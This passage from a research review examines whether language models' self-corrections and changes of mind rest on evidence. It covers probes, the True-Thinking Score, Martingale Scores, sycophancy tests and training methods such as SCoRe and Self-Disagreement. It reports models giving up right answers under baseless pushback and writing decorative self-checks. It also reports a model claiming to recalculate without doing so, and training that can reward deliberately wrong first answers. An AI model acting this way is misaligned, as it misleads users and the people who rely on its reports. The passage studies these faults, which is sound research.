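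The published figures support a weaker claim. They compare the number of second thoughts per step (one paragraph of reasoning) in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout with the number in all other traces.

| Second thoughts per step on MMLU | Always highly confident | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 wrote a second thought about every 50 steps when the probe was confident throughout and about every 22 steps otherwise. The difference is clear, but it doesn't show that R1 reconsiders almost exclusively when it is unsure. Together with R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step, these rates imply that about 15% of its second thoughts came from the highly confident traces. The same calculation gives about 10% for GPT-OSS. These shares are low partly because the confident traces contained fewer steps.

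The comparison also puts some traces without a shift in belief in the same group as traces with one. A trace in which the probe stayed at 70% throughout, for example, would fall in that group. Harder questions probably make a model both less confident and more likely to write "Wait", so a model that had only learned to sound careful on difficult questions would produce the same pattern.

If written second thoughts reflect changes of belief, they should occur near those changes. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points between two steps in the probability of the leading answer, then looked at the next ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, second thoughts were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, so the text may have reflected a change that had already happened. On GPQA-Diamond, there was no such relationship. A second thought did not make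 a later shift noticeably more likely in either set.

The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. The main text describes second thoughts as coming before the shifts, but the appendix reports that on MMLU they followed 59% of shifts and 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, second thoughts were less common after a shift. The patterns also changed with the size of the shift and the number of steps the researchers chose. The researchers conclude, reasonably, that timing shows no consistent link between second thoughts and shifts.

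In individual traces, the written correction can still closely match a change inside the model. One question asked what Python 3 prints for a line of Python 2-style code. R1 leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ and changed its answer, and the probe's output changed at about the same point.

### Movement of belief and movement of evidence

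A probe can help identify a performed update. If a serious doubt appears in the text and neither the probe's reading nor a forced answer changes, the model's leaning probably didn't change either. But a probe can't distinguish an evidence-based update from an unsupported one, because the model's leaning changes in both cases.

In the fence exchange, for example, a probe's probability for 11 might drop from 0.95 to 0.20 when the model writes that it counted the end post twice, even though 11 was right. In the Python trace, the probe shows a change inside the model, but the change is justified by a fact about Python that anyone can look up.

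These probes are trained to predict the answer the model will eventually give, which isn't quite the same as the answer it currently favours. A model could contain enough information for a probe to predict its final answer before the model has combined that information. Forced answering partly addresses this problem by making the model answer immediately, but it interrupts the model in an unusual way. In the smaller R1 models, forced answers were often less accurate than the probe, perhaps for that reason.

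A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. In their study of stored confidence, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations and found that the model's confidence rating changed too. To test a written second thought, researchers must also intervene, by removing, altering or replacing it and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Removing and altering reflective text

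Liu and colleagues removed some second thoughts by setting the probability of "wait" to zero wherever the model had given the word a low probability. Reasoning traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter in five models with almost no change in accuracy, so many of the low-probability "waits" were unnecessary. The test provides little evidence about high-probability "waits", which the method left in place. A model that needed to reconsider could also still do so in other words.

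Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the content of individual reasoning steps. Suppose a trace works out the number of fence posts and then checks it with "ten gaps need eleven posts". The researchers slightly change the numbers before the check, leave the check unchanged, and ask for an answer immediately. A model that relies on the check will still answer 11, while one that ignores it will give an answer based on the altered numbers.

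Their True-Thinking Score combines this test with another in which the earlier steps stay intact. Let $C$ be the earlier steps, $s$ the step under test and $y^*$ the model's original final answer, with a prime for a version in which the numbers have changed:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The first difference shows whether the answer needs the step when everything else is intact, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer when the rest is unreliable. A step counts as "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means that altering it changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these were intermediate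 calculations, but some were self-checks.

In one example, a model's self-check was correct, but the model ignored it and gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps to a model's activations could lead it to follow a check it had previously ignored and correct the earlier error.

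A model can get a low score without having ignored the step. It may have detected that the altered number was wrong and not used it, much as the R1 models in the planted-error study recovered from false sums without mentioning them. Changing numbers is also a poor way to test sentences that contain none, such as "Wait, let me reconsider".

### Replacing a sentence and letting the model continue

The main effect of "Wait, let me reconsider" may be on what the model writes next, which a test that demands an answer straight away will miss. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, allowed for this by letting the model continue. For each sentence in 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that began just before it, so that the model could write something else. They then compared the final answers:

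$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when sentence $S$ stays, and $p(A')$ is the distribution when the model writes a different sentence $T$ in its place. The condition $T \not\approx S$ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same as $S$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

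Sentences that planned the next steps or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense because a sentence like "Wait, that can't be right" contains no number for an immediate answer to use, but it can send the model back to an earlier step and so change the calculations that follow. The True-Thinking Score relies on immediate answers, so it probably underrates such sentences.

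These results come from one model and ten problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved each one 25% to 75% of the time. They also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so they didn't test the double-checks that models write once they have settled on an answer. Importance measures only the size of a sentence's effect, so a sentence that regularly turned right answers into wrong ones would score as high as one that did the reverse.

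When a model writes its final answer, it seems to rely mainly on the last line of its reasoning trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested this on questions that require facts from several documents. Given only that line, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B scored within 2.0 points of their scores with the full trace. Removing that line lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. A long second thought that leaves the conclusion unchanged may therefore have little further influence on the answer.

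### Adding a second thought

If second thoughts help a model reason, adding them should help when it is stuck. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each trace off after that answer, and prompted the model to work out the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers. A fresh attempt might also have corrected some of them, and because all 62 answers were wrong, the experiment couldn't measure how often the same prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

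*Reflective Confidence* (2025) compares reflection with a fresh attempt. Its method monitors the model's confidence as it writes and intervenes when confidence falls. When the model went back to the last sentence and tried again from there, 35.4% of these attempts ended in a right answer, compared with 65.8% when it was prompted to reflect on its reasoning. Reflection used about 9% more tokens overall, which seems too little to explain so large a difference. The effect on the final score is less certain. After a vote among 32 attempts per problem, accuracy was 76.7% with restarts and 83.3% with reflection, a difference of only two problems if the test had 30, as the percentages suggest.

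d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared second thoughts that models wrote unprompted with ones that the researchers triggered. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The models' own changes of strategy weren't reliably helpful even when entropy was high. But when the researchers asked again and added "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy on uncertain problems improved, with a gain of 8.4 points on MATH-500. Part of that gain could come from having a second attempt at all. The small models in this study seem to have been able to make use of a second look, but they didn't choose the right moments for one.

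## How to test whether a change of mind rests on evidence

A model may change its answer because a critique found an error, because the critique sounded stern, or because someone asked again. The transcript can look the same in all three cases. To tell these causes apart, researchers can look for patterns across many updates, or vary one part of the conversation at a time and see whether the model still changes its answer.

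### The slope of belief changes

He and colleagues turned the martingale property into a statistic that shows whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. They record the probability of "yes" on many yes-or-no questions before and after a model reasons, then fit a straight line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the line misses. The Martingale Score $M$ is the estimated slope. If $x_i$ is the distance of the prior belief on question $i$ from the average prior, and $d_i$ is the distance of the change on that question from the average change, then

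$$M = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, d_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

For a rational reasoner, the expected slope is zero. Four invented questions show how the calculation works:

| Belief before | Belief after | Change | Distance of prior from its average (0.50) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.04 | +0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 | +0.30 | 0.024 |

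The average change is zero. The products add up to 0.06 and the squared distances add up to 0.20, so $M$ is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. High beliefs rose and low beliefs fell, a pattern that He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Excessive self-doubt would produce a negative slope. A model that moved every belief a fifth of the way towards 0.5 would have a slope of −0.20. But the slope detects self-doubt only if $b$ is the probability of a fixed claim. Studies of self-critique usually record the model's confidence in its own first answer, and if a critique lowers that confidence by 0.2 in every case, the slope is zero. The average change would reveal the drop, so anyone who uses the slope to study self-critique should also report the average change.

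He et al. tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from prediction sites and were about events after the models' training data ended. The second kind came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions. In the third kind, the model acted as a conference official and decided whether to accept a research paper after reading its abstract and reviews.

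When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive slope, and 48 of these were statistically significant. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference. The average slope across domains and reasoning methods was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no system prompt. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of 18 slopes were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

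Forecasts were also less accurate when the slope was steeper in either direction. He and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened (0 or 1). Always answering 50% gives 0.25. Step-by-step forecasts did slightly better than 0.25 when the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse when it was about 0.04. The researchers didn't establish this link for decisions to accept or reject papers, and suggest that acceptance is too noisy a standard.

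### What the score can miss

A score of zero doesn't show that a model's updates rest on evidence, because a model that tossed a coin after each question and moved its belief up or down by 0.1 would also score zero on average. A positive slope can come from useful reasoning, because if a model's first estimates are too cautious, moving them away from 0.5 makes them more accurate. In the study, reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average.

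Errors in measuring the prior push the slope down. If a figure happens to come out too high, the later one will probably be lower, which looks like a loss of confidence. For a rational reasoner whose true priors have variance $\sigma_b^2$ and whose measured priors contain independent errors with variance $\sigma_e^2$, the expected slope is roughly

$$M \approx -\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

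If the priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors have one of 0.10, the slope is −0.20, which is steeper than any step-by-step result in the study. One remedy is to measure each prior twice, independently, and use one measurement to calculate the change and the other to predict it.

He et al. had a judge model, GPT-4o, read each trace and estimate the probability of "yes" after every step, rather than asking the reasoning models for their beliefs. They told GPT-4o to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so its estimates show how the text would affect a reader, and the reasoning model's own confidence may differ. Two people who did the same task agreed well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but their agreement doesn't show whether the estimates match the reasoning model's confidence.

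The judge also saw all the steps at once, though it was told to base each estimate only on the current and earlier ones. If later steps influenced its estimate of the prior, that estimate would already lean toward the coming change. This would produce a positive slope even for a rational reasoner, whereas random error would produce a negative one.

Even with perfect measurements, the score applies only to a set of updates. If a model raises its belief from 0.80 to 0.88, no slope can show whether it found a good argument.

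### Drift from repeating the question

Answers can also drift when nobody criticises them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for a long run of answers to the same multiple-choice question, one letter per line. The model could see its earlier answers but received no new facts. The researchers then calculated the probability of each option from the model's raw scores.

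If the model obeyed the martingale property, the average probability of each option would be the same at every position in the run. Instead, the averages shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five answers from separate calls into the prompt greatly reduced this drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

A stable belief could still be inaccurate or poorly calibrated. On questions about everyday life, answers based on the whole run were right 50.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% when the researchers asked the question directly. Adding the five separate answers to the prompt brought accuracy back to 78.0%. With those answers included, fine-tuning reduced calibration error on two tests but raised it from 0.128 to 0.157 on a third. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary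 for Bayesian reasoning but not sufficient for good calibration.

A self-critique usually comes right after the first answer, when this drift was greatest. The drift may differ in size in ordinary conversations, because the request for a long run of letters was unusual. But if researchers attribute every change to the critique, they will count any drift as part of its effect.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

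A confidence figure also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one coin has come up heads once in two tosses and another 20 times in 40. An observer who began with no view about either coin should give both a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If each coin then comes up heads, the estimate should rise to 60% for the first coin but only to 51% for the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave models evidence about a coin, added $m$ new tosses, and fitted

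$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

where $p_{\text{post}}$ is the final estimate, $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ is the share in the new tosses. The slopes $a$ and $S$ show how much each affects the estimate, $c$ is a constant, and $w$ is the weight. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has $a = 0.78$ and $S = 0.195$, so $w$ is 64.

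The nine open models in the study, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, were rarely close to that. They treated 64 tosses as worth 20 to 53 when they saw the full sequence, and 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. But when three models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the totals and used them, and treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 in either format. If they miscounted, their answers followed the wrong total.

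A model that lowers its confidence from 95% to 60% after a critique may have found a real problem or reacted to the tone, and it would report the same 60% either way. Giving the model further evidence would show how firmly it holds the new figure, but not whether the critique was right, since the models in Li and colleagues' study misjudged how much weight even real evidence deserved.

### Seven comparisons

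An experimenter can find out what caused a change of answer by saving the conversation just after the first answer and continuing it in several ways. The table combines seven checks into one procedure.

| Step | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Record confidence before the critique, then again after it | A performed update, if the text announces a change but the answer and confidence stay the same |
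| 2. Ask again with no critique | An unsupported update caused by repetition |
| 3. Substitute a critique of another answer, with the same length and tone | An unsupported update caused by the appearance of criticism |
| 4. Run the critic on known right and known wrong answers | Whether an objection can support an evidence-based update at all |
| 5. Reword the critique neutrally | An unsupported update caused by wording |
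| 6. Check the alleged error with a tool | An evidence-based update if the error is real, or a false critique if it isn't |
| 7. Judge the critique in a fresh context | An unsupported update caused by the earlier conversation |

The confidence readings in step 1 should come from separate copies of the conversation, because asking for a score can make a model easier to persuade. Token probabilities or a probe can supplement the stated score where available. The wording of the question also matters. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that pushback could make models answer "no" more often both to "Was this wrong?" and to "Was this acceptable?" In a test that uses only one of these questions, some of that habit will look like a change of view.

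Their study is also a precedent for step 2. They replayed about 760,000 short conversations with eleven commercial models and paired each with a version that differed only in leaving out the pushback line. The effect of the line is the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it. Even without pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems, so the subtraction can make a large difference.

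A control should change only one thing. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an earlier benchmark, SycEval, changed two. It compared pushback after a model's answer with pushback before any answer, but in its simplest form only the pushback before an answer named a specific alternative, so a difference in results could come from the timing or from the named answer. The baseline also has to come from the model under test, because rates vary between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content produced a sycophantic response in 38.6% of cases from Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% from Mistral-7B.

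The borrowed critique in step 3 works like a placebo in a drug trial. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used a similar control to test whether small code models benefit from learning how their programs failed. The models retried 290 tasks after seeing their failed code with either facts from running it or generic comments in the same layout. They solved 15 more tasks with the facts than with the comments. But they solved 26 tasks with the facts and also 26 when they generated new programs instead. The study needed both comparisons to show that the facts helped the models but gave no practical advantage over starting again.

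In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), İşcan therefore requires feedback to beat both a version with no intervention and a placebo in the same format. Feedback built from learned error patterns failed this test, solving 10 of 40 tasks at an initial screening compared with 12 for the placebo. (That doesn't show the two were equally good, which he didn't test.)

A placebo must not contain the same clues as the real critique. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small agents repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Replacing the failed call with a different one produced most of the effect, but the two calls were variations on the same correct call and shared most of their text. For the fence problem, a critique of another counting problem would be a poor placebo if it also claimed an off-by-one error. A critique of a percentage calculation would be better, provided it matches the real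 critique in length and confident tone.

In step 4, counting how often the critic objects to right and wrong answers gives the likelihood ratio of its objections. Running the rest of the procedure on the same answers shows how often the model changes its answer. A model often holds wrong answers less firmly, so they may be easier to overturn regardless of the critique. Huang and Zhang found that a user's opposing opinion changed moral judgements about 40 percentage points more often when the model was nearly evenly divided than when it was consistent. The borrowed critique shows how much of the gap between how often wrong and right answers are overturned comes from this difference in firmness.

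Another test used arithmetic problems to separate models that recalculate from models that give in. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51.1 points more often than right ones, and most of its changes came with written calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. When it showed no work, it changed its answer 98% of the time. In one transcript, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value.

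The neutral version in step 5 should keep the disputed step and the proposed correction but drop apologies, words such as "clearly", and phrases that presuppose a mistake. Someone who doesn't know the right answer should confirm that the original and neutral versions make the same claim. In step 6, the tool has to test that claim, not just rerun the model's own formula.

In step 7, a new conversation contains only the question and the alleged error, without the draft, the apology or any mention of the author. This also removes the extra confidence that models can get from seeing their first answer, but it doesn't remove a misconception that the author and critic share.

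### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a critic on 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. All the numbers here are invented.

| What the model receives | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The question again | 12 | 14 |
| A mismatched critique | 35 | 38 |
| The real critique | 40 | 55 |
| The real critique, reworded neutrally | 24 | 46 |

The model changes 95 answers when given the real critiques and 73 when given the mismatched ones, so the content of the critiques accounts for a net 22 of the 95 changes, or 23%. Asking again would have produced 26 changes, and the appearance of criticism accounts for the other 47.

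The critique's content does seem to help somewhat, because with it the model overturns 17 more wrong answers and only five more right ones. But the difference of 12 is uncertain. If the four groups were separate samples, its 95% margin of error would be about 19 points, and the developer would need roughly 1,000 answers of each kind to reduce that to six. Testing both critiques on the same answers, as here, allows a more precise comparison that counts only the cases where the two critiques led to different results.

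With neutral wording, the model keeps 16 more right answers but also leaves nine more wrong ones uncorrected. The original tone therefore did more harm than good at this level of accuracy, even though the critiques made the same claims in both versions.

On yes-or-no questions, the original critic would raise accuracy in this balanced test from 50% to 57.5%, which might still please the developer. But on a task where the model starts at 80%, changing right and wrong answers at the same rates would lower accuracy to 59%. When the model changed an answer on that task, the old answer would still have a 74% chance of being right, down only slightly from 80%.

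Suppose a tool then confirms the alleged error in 30 of the 55 overturned wrong answers and two of the 40 overturned right ones. (A right answer can contain a real slip that doesn't affect the result.) On the task with 80% accuracy, the chance that the old answer was right falls to 21% when the tool confirms an error. A developer who accepts only confirmed changes loses some corrections but keeps nearly all the right answers that would otherwise have been overturned.

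### A single answer with no known solution

Most users have one answer and nothing to compare it with, so the most useful thing they can do is turn the critique into a claim that someone can check. For example, they can check "You counted the end post twice" by listing the posts at 0, 3, 6 metres and so on up to 30, which gives 11 posts. Even when the full solution is hard to verify, one disputed step may be easy to check by calculating it, looking it up in a document or using a different method.

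A user can also give the critic the other answer in a new conversation. If its objection to 10 posts is as convincing as its objection to 11, the objection to 11 is weak evidence. If it objects only to 11, the objection deserves more attention, though the critic could be making the same mistake both times.

The comparison with a mismatched critique also works for a single question, if the developer samples many continuations. If the real critique overturns the answer in 15 of 20 continuations and a mismatched one does so in 14, the change is almost no evidence about fence posts. If the mismatched critique overturns it in only 1, the model is responding to the real critique's content, which may still be false.

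Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to compare an update with the model's own probabilities when nobody knows the answer. They worked with uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. In separate prompts, they asked how likely an outcome $X$ was, how likely some evidence $E$ would be if $X$ were true or false, and how likely $X$ was given $E$. Bayes' rule predicts the last figure from the others:

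$$P^*(X\mid E)=\frac{\hat P(E\mid X)\,\hat P(X)}{\hat P(E\mid X)\,\hat P(X)+\hat P(E\mid \neg X)\,(1-\hat P(X))}$$

In an invented example, a model estimates that its answer has an 80% chance of being right. It also estimates that it would write a critique like the one it just wrote for 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the critique should lower its confidence to about 76%, so a fall to 40% would be far more than its own estimates justify.

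For a single answer, only a large mismatch means much. In the six models whose errors the study tabulates, the direct estimates typically differed from the Bayesian figure by 0.20 to 0.45, even when the prompt contained nobody's opinion. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong if it misjudges how often it would criticise a right answer. Where they exist, the figures from step 4 are a better guide, because they come from similar questions with known answers.

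Atwell and colleagues also varied whose opinion the prompt contained. Llama 3.2 1B's estimate hardly changed in response to a prediction from a named third party, but when the user made the same prediction, it shifted enough to turn 50% into 76%. A developer can run a similar test by attributing the same self-critique to the model, to another model or to nobody. If the answer changes with the attribution, something besides the reasons in the critique is influencing it.

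If none of these checks is possible, a new answer shouldn't replace the old one just because it came later. The user can keep both as candidates and base their confidence in each on how often the model's first and revised answers have been right on similar questions.

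## Training models to judge criticism of their own answers

Users often can't check an answer, but developers can train a model on questions whose answers they already know and reward it for responding well to criticism. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The difficulty is choosing what the program should score.

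### What a reward for right answers leaves out

The simplest score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But if the model answers each question only once, it is never shown an objection in training, so any change in how it handles objections is a side effect.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained the small open model Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it as it learned. Its first answers improved from 67.6% to 71.4% correct, but the share of right answers it gave up when challenged rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. (That rate jumped around from one checkpoint to the next, and a comparison that used all 30 checkpoints put the rise at 4.4 points.)

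Rewarding right answers does little to improve error detection either. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that criticises its own reasoning. After learning from examples, the model approved 98.8% of its right answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers and correct formatting raised the share of wrong answers it caught to just 21.2%.

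One possible remedy is to reward the answer the model gives after reviewing its first one, so that a model that abandons a right answer earns 0 instead of 1. But a model can also earn full reward by getting its first answer right and never changing it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this reward in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, and the model learned to do roughly that. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

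### Two attempts and a bonus for improving

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method called SCoRe to prevent this. The model answers a question, receives a fixed message that there might be an error, and answers again. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tested fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own successful corrections. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, still fell 14.2 points between its first and second attempts. When the training data also included examples of correct answers left unchanged, accuracy rose 0.4 points between attempts, mostly because the model now made very few changes.

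SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, with a penalty that keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model can't earn more just by answering better at the start. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. With $\alpha = 10$, a repair gains 10 extra points, a capitulation loses 10, and a second attempt that leaves the outcome unchanged gets no bonus. The final-answer reward already favoured the right decision once the first answer was written, but the bonus gives that decision much more weight relative to answering well the first time.

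A large bonus for repairs could also teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this in their own training code. SCoRe's results on MATH show no sign of it, as first answers improved from 52.6% to 60.0% correct.

The trained model's second attempts were 64.4% correct, compared with 41.4% for the untrained model. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because the change in accuracy between first and second attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping right answers. Over the 500 test problems, the untrained model made 79 right answers wrong and corrected 23 wrong ones, while the trained model made seven right answers wrong and corrected 29 wrong ones. On programming exercises, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers. The share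 of problems corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share changed from right to wrong fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%.

In SCoRe, the model learns when to distrust its own work after a message that contains no reason to do so. It never has to judge an argument, so this training may not help when a critic presents a detailed case for another answer.

### A model that accepts nearly every challenge

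Abbasloo and Cheng, at Microsoft Research, built a test in which the model does face such a case. It has 327 questions and 17 challengers. Fifteen are other models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6, one is a frozen copy of the tested model from before its training, and the last is the model's own critique. The model answers each question once, and the researchers show that answer to every challenger. The model then reads the challenger's argument and gives a final answer.

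Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time when it was initially right and the challenger wrong, and 84.1% of the time when it was initially wrong and the challenger right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%. The first figure in each pair suggests that the models accepted most criticism whatever its merits, so the second may not show openness to criticism.

Gemma's habit of siding with the challenger was more reasonable than it sounds, because the challenger was right in 55% of the cases where exactly one side was right. The habit was harder to justify for Qwen3-8B, whose own answer was right in 71% of such cases.

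To see whether the models had reasons for giving in, the researchers showed three judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) 121 cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer. The judges didn't know which answer was correct. They found that in all 121 cases the model had conceded and adopted the other answer, or restated the challenge, with no valid reasoning of its own. They found the same in 49.4% of the 89 cases in which a model had rightly changed a wrong answer.

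### Learning from self-written objections

The training method, Self-Disagreement, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model sees the question and the answer, and argues against the answer even if it seems correct.
3. Back in its first role, the model reads the objection and rules on whether the objection's answer is correct.
4. It gives a final answer.

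The objector has no access to the answer key, so it can't limit its objections to wrong answers. It also receives no reward, which removes an incentive to write weak objections that are easy to dismiss. During training, the objector reached the right answer in 43% of cases where the first answer was right and 38% of cases where that answer was wrong.

A program scores everything else by comparing it with the answer key. The model earns one point for a right first answer, one for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses half a point if it gives up a right answer, or if its final answer is wrong after a correct objection to a wrong first answer. A right final answer earns double when both the first answer and the objection were wrong, because the model has to find a new answer instead of choosing between two. Unreadable output scores −0.75, and no other points or penalties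 apply.

If the model first answers the fence problem correctly with 11 and the objection argues for 10, the model scores 2.4 points for rejecting the objection and 0.5 for accepting it. If it first answers 10 and the objection correctly argues for 11, it scores 1.4 for accepting and −0.5 for refusing. Either mistake lowers the score by 1.9 points, so the reward doesn't directly favour stubbornness.

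Abbasloo and Cheng trained on 476 questions that the original model could answer sometimes but not reliably. They compared the trained model with the original and with models trained in other ways on the same questions. The first two columns below are averages over nine public benchmarks, and the last is the share of all cases in the 327-question test where the model gave up a right answer. All the objections are the model's own.

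| Qwen3-8B | First answer right | Right after objection | Right answer given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3% | 50.0% | 10.3% |
| Reward for a single answer | 54.1% | 50.1% | 13.9% |
| Reward for reviewing its answer, no objection | 54.2% | 50.8% | 15.0% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 12.2% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 1.0% |

Training reduced capitulation from 10.3% to 1.0% and raised accuracy after a challenge from 50.0% to 55.9%. As the first column shows, the trained model was already right 55.6% of the time before it read any objection, so criticising itself added 0.3 points. Training improved the first answers by 2.3 points and stopped the objections from lowering accuracy, but it didn't make self-criticism a useful way of finding better answers.

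Extra computation helped less than training. When the original model reviewed its final answer once more, it still scored 50.1%, and in the 327-question test it kept the same answer 95% of the time. A majority vote among 64 final answers scored 52.2%, below the 53.3% for a single first answer. The vote used answers given after the objection, so it doesn't show how a vote among first answers would have scored.

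Abbasloo and Cheng reran SCoRe and tested it against written objections, although its training contained none. The resulting model answered well but gave up right answers slightly more often than the original model. This shows that SCoRe doesn't prepare a model for arguments, but the original results for vague requests still stand.

Another version of the training replaced every objection with the same vague passage, which said the solution wasn't rigorous and might contain "a subtle oversight". The resulting model scored 52.7%, achieving a little under half the full gain, so some of the benefit comes from practice at being contradicted. Because the passage proposed no answer, the correct ruling was always to reject it. This version therefore removed practice at accepting good objections as well as the objections' content. With objections from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the score was 55.1%,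 no better than with the model's own.

### The right criticism it now refuses

The average improvement hides a large loss. The table shows how Qwen3-8B fared against all 17 challengers before and after training.

| First answer | Challenger | Share of cases before training | Right in the end, before | Right in the end, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 39.9% | 53.3% | 88.9% |
| wrong | right | 16.4% | 84.1% | 53.3% |
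| right | right | 28.3% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| wrong | wrong | 15.4% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

After training, the model accepted correct challenges 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. (The untrained model also kept its right answers 53.3% of the time, but this is a coincidence.) For Gemma-2 9B, acceptance fell from 93.2% to 55.4%. When a user correctly points out an error, either trained model will fail to fix it almost half the time.

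Overall accuracy still rose, from 63.5% to 75.8% for Qwen3-8B, because wrong challenges to correct answers were more than twice as common in this test as correct challenges to wrong answers. The result depends on that mix, as with the break-even rule for revision. When the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B received the same first answers and challenges, the trained version kept correct answers 36.0 percentage points more often but accepted correct criticism 25.7 points less often. At those rates, training raises accuracy only if the model's first answer is correct in more than about 42% of such disagreements.

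A strong enough critic can push the share below that. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the trained Gemma-2 9B scored 72.3%, lower than the 76.3% scored by the original model, which gave in almost every time. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose objections were much less reliable, training raised Gemma's score from 46.9% to 70.7%.

### Better judgement or more stubbornness

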